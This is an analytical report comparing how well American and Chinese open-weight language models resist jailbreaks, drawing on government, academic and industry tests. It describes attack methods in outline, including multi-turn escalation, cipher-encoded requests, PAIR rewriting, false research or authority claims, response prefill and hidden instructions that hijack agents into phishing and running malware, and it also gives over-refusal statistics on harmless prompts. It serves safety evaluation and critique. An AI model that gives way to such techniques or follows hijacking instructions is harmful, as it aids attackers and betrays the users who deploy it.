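Equal weighting can hide the difference that matters most to a particular user. A model that resists 95% of single-prompt attacks and 45% of multi-turn attacks gets the same combined score, 70, as one that resists 70% of each. The multi-turn scores are therefore worth checking separately when comparing American and Chinese models for a chatbot.

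Sambamoorthy and colleagues also warn that some cloud providers apply filters that Cisco can't turn off. A score may then reflect those filters as well as the model's own refusals. The same problem could affect the 2025 study, because Cisco tested some models through hosted services and others locally, and didn't list which were which.

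## The US government's tests of DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi

Cisco found a gap of 11 to 20 points between American and Chinese models, depending on whether Gemma 3 1B is included. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, reported a gap of 86 points between a DeepSeek model and a group of American models. It has since tested models from Z.ai and Moonshot AI, with more mixed results. Most of the American models in these tests were closed, so the tests are better evidence about the Chinese models than about how American open-weight models compare with them.

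### The 94% and the 8%

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models: R1, R1-0528 (a May 2025 update of R1) and V3.1. The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, of which only gpt-oss is open-weight.

In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under "a common jailbreaking technique", compared with 8% for the American reference models. NIST calls R1-0528 DeepSeek's most secure model, so R1 and V3.1 presumably did no better.

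The announcement doesn't give the number of requests, but a small sample is unlikely to explain the result. Even with 30 requests, the number CAISI used in a later test, the margin of error on an 86-point gap would be about 13 points either way.

The choice of jailbreak is a bigger concern, because a different common jailbreak could have produced a much smaller gap. DeepSeek V3.1 withstood most of Cisco's single prompts, so CAISI's technique must have suited DeepSeek's weaknesses far better than Cisco's typical prompt did. Two of the 30 attacks that Fang and colleagues ran on gpt-oss-120b showed that American models have such weaknesses too.

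NIST's figures are safer to quote than those in press coverage. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives 95–100% for DeepSeek and 5–12% for the American models. The DeepSeek range conflicts with NIST's own 94%, unless it covers only R1 and V3.1 or divides the requests differently. The article also says CAISI ran every model from local weights, which can't be right for GPT-5, GPT-5-mini or Opus 4, because their developers have never published the weights.

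### Whether the 8% includes gpt-oss

gpt-oss is the only open-weight model among the four, so the 94% and 8% figures are relevant to this comparison only if gpt-oss is in the group that scored 8%. NIST's announcement gives a single figure for that group and doesn't list the models in it.

NIST compared DeepSeek with American "frontier" models for agent hijacking, but with "reference" models for jailbreaks. It also called the model in its cost comparison a "reference" model, and Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies that model as GPT-5 mini. This wording suggests, though only weakly, that the reference group extends beyond the most capable models, and it may include gpt-oss.

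If the 8% average includes gpt-oss, that model's compliance rate can't have been very high. If the figure is a plain average of all four American models, their rates add up to 32%, so gpt-oss can't have exceeded 32% even if the other three never complied. The limit is 24% for an average of three models and 16% for an average of two. Even at 32%, gpt-oss's rate would be 62 percentage points lower than R1-0528's, which would be strong evidence that an American open-weight model resisted that particular jailbreak better. If CAISI left gpt-oss out of the average, the 8% describes closed models only.

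A separate score for gpt-oss would be especially useful because a large difference between its jailbreak rate and R1-0528's would be hard to attribute to age or ability. OpenAI released gpt-oss about ten weeks after R1-0528 came out. On the eight tests of ability listed in CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, gpt-oss did better on the two cybersecurity tests and R1-0528 did better on the other six, though by more than six points on only one of those.

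Earlier tests don't show how gpt-oss would have scored, because it resisted the known jailbreaks in OpenAI's test but not the single prompt that NBC News used.

### How much DeepSeek's own filters matter

GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Opus 4 run only on servers that their developers or partner companies control. Part of the 86-point gap could therefore come from filters on those servers, which a downloaded copy of R1-0528 doesn't have.

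DeepSeek's researchers describe the same problem in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). They collected 2,232 jailbreaking instructions and combined them at random with questions from their safety tests. Overall, R1 rejected 79.8% of requests and OpenAI's closed model o1 rejected 87.3%. The researchers attribute these high rates partly to each model's "risk control system", their term for the filters around it. They conclude that jailbreaks are a worse problem for open models than for closed ones because a locally run copy has no such system.

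With filters in place, DeepSeek measured a gap of only 7.5 points between its model and an American one. The result is hard to compare with CAISI's, because DeepSeek tested its own product, used the original R1 and chose its own jailbreaks. It still suggests that the 94% figure is a poor guide to what users of DeepSeek's hosted service would see.

### GLM-5.2 and malicious requests

CAISI published a more detailed assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July 2026. The cybersecurity part used 30 requests, each sent in a single message, about planning attacks, writing exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws) and other malicious code, sabotage, and evading defences. Many such tasks are as useful to defenders as to attackers, so CAISI gave every request a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose.

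CAISI sent each request plainly and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. It used judge models to classify whether each reply fully complied. It also measured how detailed each reply was by calculating what share of the keywords relevant to the request appeared in it.

GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests, even when jailbroken. The best jailbreak tended to make its replies less detailed, which is consistent with Souly and colleagues' finding that jailbreaks often make a model's answers worse. CAISI shows the compliance rates in a bar chart and gives no figures for them in the text. The rates are also rough, because with 30 requests, a measured rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

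Picking the best jailbreak can also make a model look weaker than it is. Suppose each of the 30 jailbreaks works 10% of the time. On a set of 30 requests, some will do better than others by luck, and if their results are independent, the best will succeed about 22% of the time on average. CAISI avoided this problem in its test of agent hijacking by choosing the best attack on one set of scenarios and measuring it on another. It doesn't describe such a split for the jailbreaks. If it used the same requests for both steps, GLM-5.2 probably resists jailbreaks slightly better than its low rate suggests.

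GLM-5.2 appears to have resisted jailbreaks far better than R1-0528, even though CAISI chose from 30 jailbreaks to attack it. The two tests may have used different requests, so the size of the improvement is unknown. But CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was potentially more robust against jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. R1-0528's 94% is therefore a bad estimate for Chinese models in general.

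### Exploits and biology

The same model never refused to develop exploits when CAISI tested it as an agent. The test used ten tasks from ExploitBench, a public benchmark by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. In each task, the model gets a version of Chrome's JavaScript engine with a known flaw, along with the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. CAISI counted how many messages the model completed before it refused or a filter blocked it, up to a limit of 300.

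GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten tasks, but its true refusal rate on such tasks could still be as high as about 26%, so "never" describes only this sample. Still, the contrast with the 30 malicious requests is clear. GLM-5.2 refused when the user stated a criminal purpose and helped when the task looked like ordinary security research. CAISI similarly concluded that the safeguards don't fully prevent help with attacks "in the absence of overtly malicious framing".

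This is a failure to refuse a plain request. An attacker who doesn't mention a criminal purpose has no refusal to overcome, so resistance to jailbreaks offers little protection against this kind of work. But a model that always refused such requests would be less useful to defenders, who build exploits to find out how serious a flaw is.

Axios had reported in June, citing Jason Baker of the security firm GuidePoint Security, that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could jailbreak GLM-5.2 for hacking. That seems to contradict CAISI's result. The forum users may have had better jailbreaks than the 30 public ones, or they may have counted requests that simply left out the malicious purpose as jailbreaks. The forum discussions don't include a success rate, so they can't resolve the apparent contradiction.

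GLM-5.2 answered more of CAISI's sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail, with and without a jailbreak. It answered fewer than the other Chinese models in the test. CAISI keeps these questions private, but it describes them as sensitive and the cybersecurity requests as malicious. Some of the biology questions may therefore have legitimate uses that Z.ai chose to allow.

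The biology test also measured compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a confident wrong answer could score as highly as a correct one. Jailbreaks often made answers less detailed here too. The result is better evidence that Z.ai has a different policy on what its model should refuse than that the model is easier to jailbreak.

### American filters on, Chinese filters off

The American models CAISI lists for the GLM-5.2 safeguard tests are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, none of which is open-weight. CAISI accessed them through cloud services with system-level safeguards on, including specialised classifiers where the developer had set them up. It ran GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 without adding such safeguards.

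This can reverse a ranking. Suppose that, without its provider's filter, a closed model complies with 30 of 100 jailbroken requests. The filter catches 24 of those, so the tester records a compliance rate of 6%. An open-weight model with no filter complies with 20 of the same 100 requests, so its rate is 20%. The open-weight model has better refusal training, but its measured rate is more than three times as high.

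CAISI's set-up reflects how each model normally reaches users, but it can't show whether American developers train their models to refuse more reliably, or whether gpt-oss is safer than GLM-5.2. CAISI could have answered the first question by also sending the 30 malicious requests to the versions of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 it had used to measure the models' full abilities. Those versions had the system-level safeguards off but the refusal training intact, so the results would have shown how much of the American lead came from filters. To answer the second question, CAISI would only have needed to test a copy of gpt-oss on the same servers as the Chinese models.

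The set-up was careful in other respects. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 with the developer's recommended settings and maximum reasoning, which removes a doubt that applies to Cisco's 2025 study. It used a compressed version of the weights because Z.ai appears to serve that version to its own users. To check for errors, it reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two science and mathematics benchmarks, but matching those scores doesn't show that compression left the model's refusals unchanged.

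CAISI also warned that results, especially for safeguards, might differ when GLM-5.2 runs on Z.ai's own service or is hosted by another company. A business that buys access through such a company can't assume that CAISI's rates apply.

### Agent hijacking

CAISI also tested DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models for agent hijacking, using instructions hidden in what the agent reads. According to NIST, agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on American frontier models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 resisted the most effective of 31 public attacks every time.

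CAISI then ran an automated search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more attempts than the other open-weight models tested, but fewer than the closed American ones. The American models again had their providers' safeguards on. The comparison left out gpt-oss, which has known problems with hidden instructions.

### Kimi, DeepSeek V4 Pro and the missing jailbreak tests

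CAISI has published evaluations of several other Chinese models, but having a government evaluation doesn't mean that a model has had a jailbreak test:

| Chinese model | Published | Jailbreaks | American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | September 2025 | One common technique | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | None | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss |
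| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | None | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Best of 30 | GPT-5.5, Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 (safeguard tests) |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | None | Closed models |

The Kimi K2 Thinking evaluation covers ability, political censorship and downloads. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) measured ability and cost. Neither evaluation reports how often the model refuses harmful requests, so neither can support a claim that these models are easy to misuse. CAISI did compare GLM-5.2 with a DeepSeek V4 model in the GLM-5.2 safeguard tests, and GLM-5.2 did better on biology.

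CAISI evaluated Kimi K3 jointly with the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes one finding about safeguards: they did not stop the model from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. As with GLM-5.2, the testers did not report using a jailbreak. They published the result on July 23, a few days before Moonshot AI was due to release the weights.

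Kimi K3 was better at cyberattacks than the older GLM-5.2. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate route for the attacker, so a real target would have been harder to attack.

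The leading American models did much better, reaching 28.5 steps on average, but they ran with their system-level safeguards switched off. That makes sense for comparing ability, but it means the evaluation has no American results to compare with its finding about safeguards. The public versions of those models might have blocked the attack at an early step, and the testers didn't report whether they would.

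Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Moonshot AI has since reduced the offensive cyber abilities of a later model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the reduction worked, a user who got past the model's refusals would get less help with cyberattacks, so the K3 result may not apply to it.

### GLM-5.3

CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3's cybersecurity abilities on September 17, 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, NIST described GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model so far for cybersecurity tasks and put it about four months behind the leading American systems.

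The published figures on how often GLM-5.3's safeguards fail come from Anthropic, an American competitor. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. The same attacks never worked on "safeguarded Claude models". The comparison is uneven in the same way as CAISI's, because Anthropic compared an open-weight model with its own closed models and their protections.

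The AI security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks it was given without using a jailbreak, The Straits Times reports. This is consistent with CAISI's results when it asked GLM-5.2 to develop exploits. Irregular's finding doesn't show how well GLM-5.3 resists jailbreaks, because the model didn't refuse the plain requests.

It is unclear whether Z.ai's refusal training got worse between the two versions. CAISI's malicious requests stated their purpose openly, while Anthropic ran simulated attacks with techniques it chose, so both results could be correct for the same model.

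### The politics of the DeepSeek report

NIST's announcement of the DeepSeek results opened with a political message from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI carried out the evaluation under President Trump's AI Action Plan, which directs the centre to study Chinese models. NIST describes CAISI as part of its effort to advance American leadership in AI.

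CAISI had tested three models from one Chinese company, so its results can't justify Lutnick's warning about foreign AI in general. Some of the press also overgeneralized, including the South China Morning Post in *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025). GLM-5.2's results the following summer showed how misleading such generalizations were.

Soon after the report's release, Eric Hartford, a developer of open-weight models, attacked it in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* as a political hit piece that serves American commercial interests. He acknowledges that he has a stake in the argument, since he makes Dolphin and other models that don't refuse requests.

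He doesn't dispute the main jailbreak finding, and agrees that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak than American models with extensive safety training. He says this is because DeepSeek spends less on such training. That may be right, but he cites no spending figures, and the reason doesn't matter to someone running the weights.

His best objection is that CAISI left Llama and Mistral out of its reference models. He argues that a wider comparison would have shown a weakness of open models generally, rather than one particular to DeepSeek. Cisco's results from that November partly support him. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 2 both did worse than DeepSeek V3.1 in long conversations, and the three were within six points of one another on single prompts.

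But Hartford is wrong that CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open model. One of the four American models was gpt-oss. He himself calls gpt-oss-120b "hilariously easy to jailbreak", but gives no data. The tests in earlier sections support that description for a few well-fitted attacks and contradict it for most others.

Hartford also wanted CAISI to test early American models such as GPT-3. That would show how much American developers have progressed since 2020, but a company choosing a model in 2025 was choosing among current ones. His longest complaint is that the report contains no evidence of backdoors or spyware in DeepSeek's weights, though the jailbreak result doesn't depend on there being any.

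### What can be said for CAISI

Hartford objects that CAISI used private benchmarks, which outsiders can't check. This is a real drawback, because nobody else can rerun the biology questions or see how many have legitimate uses. But secrecy also prevents developers from training on the test. OpenAI, for example, had time to train on the public jailbreaks it used on gpt-oss. CAISI could let an independent tester such as UK AISI run the private questions, which would preserve most of this protection and partly address Hartford's objection.

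Another strength of the GLM-5.2 test is that it used the best of 30 jailbreaks for each model. A single jailbreak, like the one in the DeepSeek test, may happen to suit one model's weaknesses. The GLM-5.2 test also measured how detailed the replies were, which helped expose answers with little substance.

CAISI's later publications include results that favor Chinese models, which suggests that the agency wasn't shaping its findings to suit Lutnick's message. CAISI (2026) called GLM-5.2's results on safeguards and security "mixed" but reported that the model performed well against jailbreaks and hijacking. In 2025, CAISI had found that GPT-5 mini cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. Seven months later, it reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the most cost-competitive American model on five of seven benchmarks.

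## Two 2026 rankings in which Chinese open models did well

CAISI never published a separate jailbreak score for gpt-oss, so its tests don't show how an American open-weight model compares with DeepSeek's R1-0528. A ranking from Qatar includes both models. In it, gpt-oss did far better than R1-0528, but Alibaba's Qwen3.5 did better than both. In a second ranking, which used plain requests about terrorism, a model from China's MiniMax ranked near the top.

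### The three jailbreak tests in aiXamine

aiXamine is a testing platform at the Qatar Computing Research Institute. Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *aiXamine*, evaluated 121 models on it, with 46 tests of safety, security and privacy. Three of the tests use jailbreaks:

- Jailbroken disguises requests with manipulative instructions or role-play, in ten categories.
- Cipher puts requests into code, such as a substitution cipher, to see whether refusals work only on readable text.
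- PAIR gives the job to a second language model, which keeps rewriting the prompt to get past the target's defences. It is the kind of iterative attack that LJ-Bench left out of its main comparison.

Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is safer, unlike with an attack success rate. The overall score is the unweighted average of the three scores. For Qwen3.5-27B, that is (99.00 + 99.72 + 99.65) / 3, or 99.46.

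| Model | Country | PAIR | Jailbroken | Cipher | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | China | 99.00 | 99.72 | 99.65 | 99.46 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | China | 98.00 | 99.83 | 99.90 | 99.24 |
| gpt-oss-120b | US | 88.00 | 99.79 | 87.98 | 91.92 |
| gpt-oss-20b | US | 72.00 | 99.64 | 91.37 | 87.67 |
| Gemma 4 31B | US | 47.00 | 98.34 | 75.42 | 73.59 |
| Phi-4 | US | 10.00 | 96.38 | 63.92 | 56.77 |
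| DeepSeek R1-0528 | China | 11.11 | 83.13 | 61.13 | 51.79 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | US | 2.00 | 78.72 | 62.70 | 47.81 |

Qwen3.5-27B leads gpt-oss-20b by 11.8 points overall. PAIR accounts for 9 of those points, because the gap on that test is 27 points and the overall score is the average of three tests. Cipher accounts for most of the rest, and Jailbroken for almost none. Qwen3.5-27B's lead over gpt-oss-120b is 7.5 points, and PAIR and Cipher contribute about equally to it.

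Nearly all the PAIR scores are whole numbers, so the test probably used 100 requests. At that size, the margin of error on gpt-oss-20b's score of 72 is about 9 points, so chance can't explain the gap.

Testing R1-0528 with a different "common" technique could also have produced a rate far below CAISI's 94%. In aiXamine, PAIR got past the same model 89% of the time, but Jailbroken did so only 17% of the time.

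### Spread within each country

The extended results include more American models. Gemma 4 31B did much better than Gemma 3 27B (48.0), but Gemma 2 27B had scored 67.0, so Google's progress wasn't steady. The Huawei researchers had ranked Gemma 3 27B among the five safest of the 32 models they tested, which shows that rankings can depend heavily on the choice of attacks.

Llama 4 Scout scored 56.4 and Llama 3.1 8B 55.4, so the two are about equal here. The vendor tests described earlier couldn't show whether Llama 4 was weaker than its predecessor. Llama 3.3 70B did worse than Llama 3.2 1B, which scored 67.6. As with Gemma 3 1B in Cisco's test, a very small model may do well partly because it can't decode a cipher or carry out the request.

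Further training again weakened a Llama model, with Llama 3.1 8B dropping from 55.4 to 43.9 after DeepSeek trained it on R1's output. The paper's abstract reports a much larger fall, from 56.9 to 2.6, but that is for a test in which models classify sentences with altered wording, not a jailbreak test. The two are easy to mix up because *aiXamine* (2025), an earlier paper on the platform, described the same kind of test as covering jailbreaks.

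A model's country of origin is a poor predictor of its score here. Excluding distilled models, which the paper lists separately, American open-weight models range from 45.6 (the smallest Gemma 4) to 91.9 (gpt-oss-120b), and Chinese ones range from 51.8 to 99.5. A national average would mean little, since seven of the eight Chinese models are versions of Qwen3.5. DeepSeek R1 and Llama, the two models people most often compare, are both near the bottom, with DeepSeek slightly ahead.

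Deniz and colleagues also write that Qwen3.5 outperformed every model they reached through a company's servers. But the models they label GPT-5 and Claude-4.5 are GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are smaller than those labels suggest. Haiku scored 98.46, about a point below Qwen3.5-27B. The closed models had their providers' content filters on, while the researchers ran Qwen3.5 on their own machines, so its score doesn't depend on a provider's filter.

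### Does Qwen3.5 simply refuse more?

A model that refused everything would get a perfect jailbreak score. aiXamine can check for this because it also includes four tests with harmless prompts, some of which sound dangerous. The hardest of these, OR-Bench, has 1,319 prompts that come close to forbidden topics. Higher scores mean fewer wrongful refusals.

| Model | Jailbreak score | Harmless prompts, overall | OR-Bench |
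|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.5 | 79.6 | 43.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 91.9 | 72.4 | 14.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 87.7 | 74.5 | 23.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 73.6 | 85.3 | 61.0 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 51.8 | 91.5 | 77.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.8 | 94.0 | 95.0 |

On OR-Bench, gpt-oss-120b seems to have refused about 85% of harmless prompts, compared with 57% for Qwen3.5-27B, so over-refusal can't explain why Qwen3.5 beat gpt-oss.

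Refusing harmless prompts may explain part of the lead over Llama and DeepSeek, which rarely do so. Across all the models, the correlation between the jailbreak score and the harmless-prompt score was −0.39. The square of that is 0.15, so willingness to answer harmless prompts accounts for only about 15% of the variation in jailbreak scores.

Qwen3.5 also did badly on two other safety tests. Qwen3.5-27B scored 42 on a test that uses OpenAI's moderation tool and 31 on one that measures toxic language, while gpt-oss-120b scored 98 and 92. Neither test involves a jailbreak, but a company that wants a polite chatbot would care more about them than about PAIR.

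### The judge

gpt-oss-120b judged every test that had no judge of its own, which seems to include the three jailbreak tests. It would therefore have graded its own answers. If it was lenient towards itself, the true gap between it and Qwen3.5 is larger than the published one.

Deniz and colleagues rescored everything with Gemma 3 27B and found a correlation of 0.985 between the two judges. That is reassuring, but the correlation covers all nine areas of testing. In several of them the answer is simply right or wrong, so the judges could disagree more about jailbreaks. The correlation could also be high even if one judge were consistently more lenient than the other.

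*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) shows that the judging rule can change which model appears safer. The study sent 250 prompts to each of seven open-weight models and scored the same replies in different ways. When a partly harmful reply counted as a success, the attack success rate was 18.4% for the American Llama 3.1 8B and 29.2% for the Chinese Qwen2.5-7B. A rule-based judge reversed the order, with 40.8% for Llama and 22.4% for Qwen.

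Such a reversal is less likely in aiXamine, where only one of Qwen3.5-27B's PAIR results counted against it. For the order to reverse, a judge would have had to miss many harmful replies from Qwen while catching them from gpt-oss.

### Reply length and randomness

A more serious doubt is that Deniz and colleagues limited each reply to 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words. Qwen3.5 can reason at length before it answers, and if that reasoning counted towards the limit, some replies may have ended before the answer began. A judge would find nothing harmful in those replies and mark them safe. Deniz and colleagues don't report how many replies reached the limit.

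Something like this may have happened with Qwen3.5. From the 2-billion-parameter version to the 4-billion one, the jailbreak score rises from 62.8 to 98.6, while the general safety score, which includes the toxicity test, falls from 96.3 to 85.2. Better safety training should have raised both scores, but a change in the form of the replies, such as long reasoning that discusses the offensive material, could raise the first and lower the second.

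The evidence is mixed. Qwen3.5-27B did slightly better than gpt-oss-120b at classifying altered sentences. Only correct labels scored, so Qwen evidently finished its reasoning in time on most of the sentences, though a disguised request for something harmful might take longer.

gpt-oss may have benefited from the settings too. The researchers turned randomness off, and gpt-oss-20b often gets stuck repeating itself at that setting, as Lin and colleagues had found. Rerunning PAIR with a higher limit and normal randomness, then reading the hundred results for each model, would resolve most of this.

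### Better training or familiar attacks?

If the scores are roughly right, Alibaba's models improved a lot in one generation. In *ContextualJailbreak*, jailbreaks written by people succeeded on every request against Qwen3-8B and on 8% of requests against gpt-oss-120b. Qwen3.5-9B, the closest successor to Qwen3-8B in size, scored 98.8 in aiXamine.

The improvement could be narrower than it looks. The three attacks date from 2023, so Alibaba had years to train against them. AdvBench, the set of harmful requests used in these tests, is just as old and quite repetitive. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) used a subset of 50 requests to avoid duplicates and near-duplicates. A developer could easily cover most of AdvBench's topics in training.

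Memorising old prompts wouldn't be enough to resist PAIR, though, because its attacker model writes new ones. Qwen3.5 must have learned to recognise either the way PAIR disguises requests or the AdvBench requests themselves. Recognising the disguise would help against other attacks, but recognising the requests might not help with one that AdvBench doesn't contain.

*CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026), a monthly index from the security company F5, uses a different set of attacks and gives a less flattering result. In July, the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 scored 81.13, just behind Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron-3-Ultra at 83.68. The Qwen model had gained 3.55 points since the previous edition, probably because of the test or the hosting, since published weights don't normally change. The American model's lead of 2.55 points is smaller than that gain, and too small to mean much.

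F5 gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a score of 93.63 in June, about 16 points above Qwen3.5's score before the July update, whereas aiXamine had put Haiku slightly behind most of the Qwen3.5 family. F5 sells security products, tested a larger Qwen model and uses its own scale, so its figures can't be used to measure how far Qwen3.5's aiXamine score is inflated. But they suggest that a near-perfect aiXamine score reflects resistance to these three attacks rather than to jailbreaks in general.

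aiXamine also has no multi-turn conversations in which an attacker builds up to a request, and Qwen3-32B failed in 86% of those in Cisco's test. Qwen3.5 may have fixed that weakness, but aiXamine can't show it. Deniz and colleagues themselves found that a model's best and worst categories within a jailbreak test were 47 points apart on average, and concluded that resisting one style of jailbreak hardly guarantees resisting another.

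The most likely explanation is a mix of better training and familiar attacks, and the reply limit may also have raised the score. Even allowing generously for these factors, the result contradicts the claim that all Chinese open-weight models are easy to jailbreak.

### A pilot test of requests about terrorism

The second ranking appeared in *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), a press release from Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works against terrorist activity online. It was based on a pilot test of 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, with almost 2,500 graded replies. The prompts covered 26 of about 150 ways a terrorist might misuse AI. Each prompt was a single message in English, with no jailbreak, follow-up or second try after a refusal.

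The models fully refused in 57% of replies. In another 15%, they began with a refusal but then supplied the content anyway, and a check for refusal phrases would have counted these replies as safe. About a third of all replies gave an attacker usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. Comparing replies with what a web search finds addresses one weakness of HarmBench and StrongREJECT, whose scores don't show how much a reply adds to what is already public.

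Refusal rates depended heavily on the topic. The models refused around 80% of requests about explosives, but only roughly a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons and acquiring firearms. Developers seem to have focused their safety training on the most recognisable threats.

### From 17% to 42%

The models complied 17% of the time when the user declared a harmful purpose, and 42% of the time when the user asked for the same technical content but claimed to be doing research.

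The rise may be steeper for ordinary models. Third parties had removed the safety training from two of the 27 models, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If both averages include these two, and they complied equally often regardless of the reason given, the average for the other 25 would rise from about 11% to about 38%.

CAISI found the same pattern in GLM-5.2, which refused requests with an openly criminal purpose but built exploits when users didn't mention one. The pilot suggests that this pattern is common among models from several countries, not just Chinese ones, although Tech Against Terrorism's announcement didn't break the figures down by model.

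### Willingness and resistance

The pilot measures how readily a model helps with a plain request, not whether an attacker could overcome its refusals. The two can differ widely. In *ContextualJailbreak*, gpt-oss-120b never complied with a plain request but usually complied under the new attack.

Falsely claiming to be doing research is a borderline case of a jailbreak. A terrorist who poses as a researcher is manipulating the model, and the 25-point rise in compliance roughly measures how often this lie works. But a real researcher might send the same words, so some of the rise may reflect a deliberate policy of helping researchers. Either way, a refusal that depends entirely on what users say about themselves offers little protection.

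### Where the models stood

Claude, from Anthropic, and Falcon3, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with MiniMax close behind. The two stripped models and two from France's Mistral ranked lowest. The announcement lists only the top and bottom of the ranking. Llama, Qwen, Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek were also in the pilot, so they ranked somewhere in between. Their order would matter most for comparing American and Chinese models. The pilot also included OpenAI, but it is unclear whether it tested gpt-oss.

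Differences between neighbouring places in the ranking may not mean much. If the replies were spread evenly, each model gave about 92, and a compliance rate of 30% would have a margin of error of about 9 points either way. Falcon3's high place may partly reflect its small size. Tech Against Terrorism stresses how severe a model's help is over how often it refuses, and Falcon3's largest version has only ten billion parameters, so the help it gives may be less dangerous.

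The pilot is weaker evidence than aiXamine for the claim that country predicts safety. One Chinese developer's model came close to Claude on plain requests, and no American open-weight model is among the three named as safest. These results rule out a simple split in which Chinese models comply and American ones refuse, but the two groups could still differ on average, because the announcement leaves out the part of the ranking that contains most of the American and Chinese models.

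## DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi in 2026, and the American open models beside them

Qwen3.5 earned its near-perfect jailbreak score against attacks that Alibaba had had years to study. In 2026, testers attacked newer models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi, with jailbreaks they chose themselves. The models refused almost every plain harmful request, but the jailbreaks worked almost every time. Few testers did the same with American open-weight models, but those who did found Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra about as easy to misuse as Kimi.

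### FAR.AI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, asked DeepSeek V4 Pro for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. They did the work at FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety. The model blocked every plain request. The team then used three types of attack:

| Type of attack | What the attacker must control | Attacker's time | Success rate |
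|---|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak | User prompt | About 15 minutes | 100% |
| False claim of authority | User prompt and system message | About 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Response prefill | User prompt, system message and start of the reply | About 150 minutes | 99.6% |

Success rates on V4 Pro were between 98% and 100% in every subject area, and the attack that took the least effort did best. Someone had posted it on social media for use on V4 Pro's predecessor, DeepSeek V3.2, and it worked on the new model unchanged. DeepSeek either didn't train V4 Pro against this public jailbreak, or tried and failed. Other developers seem to have done better. Souly and colleagues, for example, found that one older family of attacks had stopped working on GPT-4o and Llama 3.1.

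The team sent its requests to DeepSeek's official service, so the test included any filters that DeepSeek runs there. DeepSeek's researchers had partly credited such filters for R1's much better result in their own jailbreak test. But that test picked jailbreaks at random, whereas an attacker can keep using whichever one works. A business therefore can't assume that buying access from DeepSeek will protect it.

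Struppek and colleagues don't report how many requests they sent, or whether they tried other attacks that failed. The times in the table partly make up for this by showing that finding a working attack took little effort. Fifteen minutes is far less than the 15 hours the Chicago team spent on gpt-oss-20b, but that team was developing a new attack rather than looking for an existing one.

FAR.AI reports that V4 Pro also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding while jailbroken, but gives no figures. In earlier experiments, the most effective jailbreaks tended to make a model's answers worse. None of FAR.AI's three types of attack depends on garbling the request, which may be why the answers stayed good.

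FAR.AI didn't test an American open-weight model, so its result doesn't show that one would have done better. NBC News had used a single prompt to get clear instructions from the gpt-oss models 97.2% of the time. The two tests used different questions and scoring, so their rates don't show which models are more resistant, but in each test a single prompt worked almost every time.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the prefill attack

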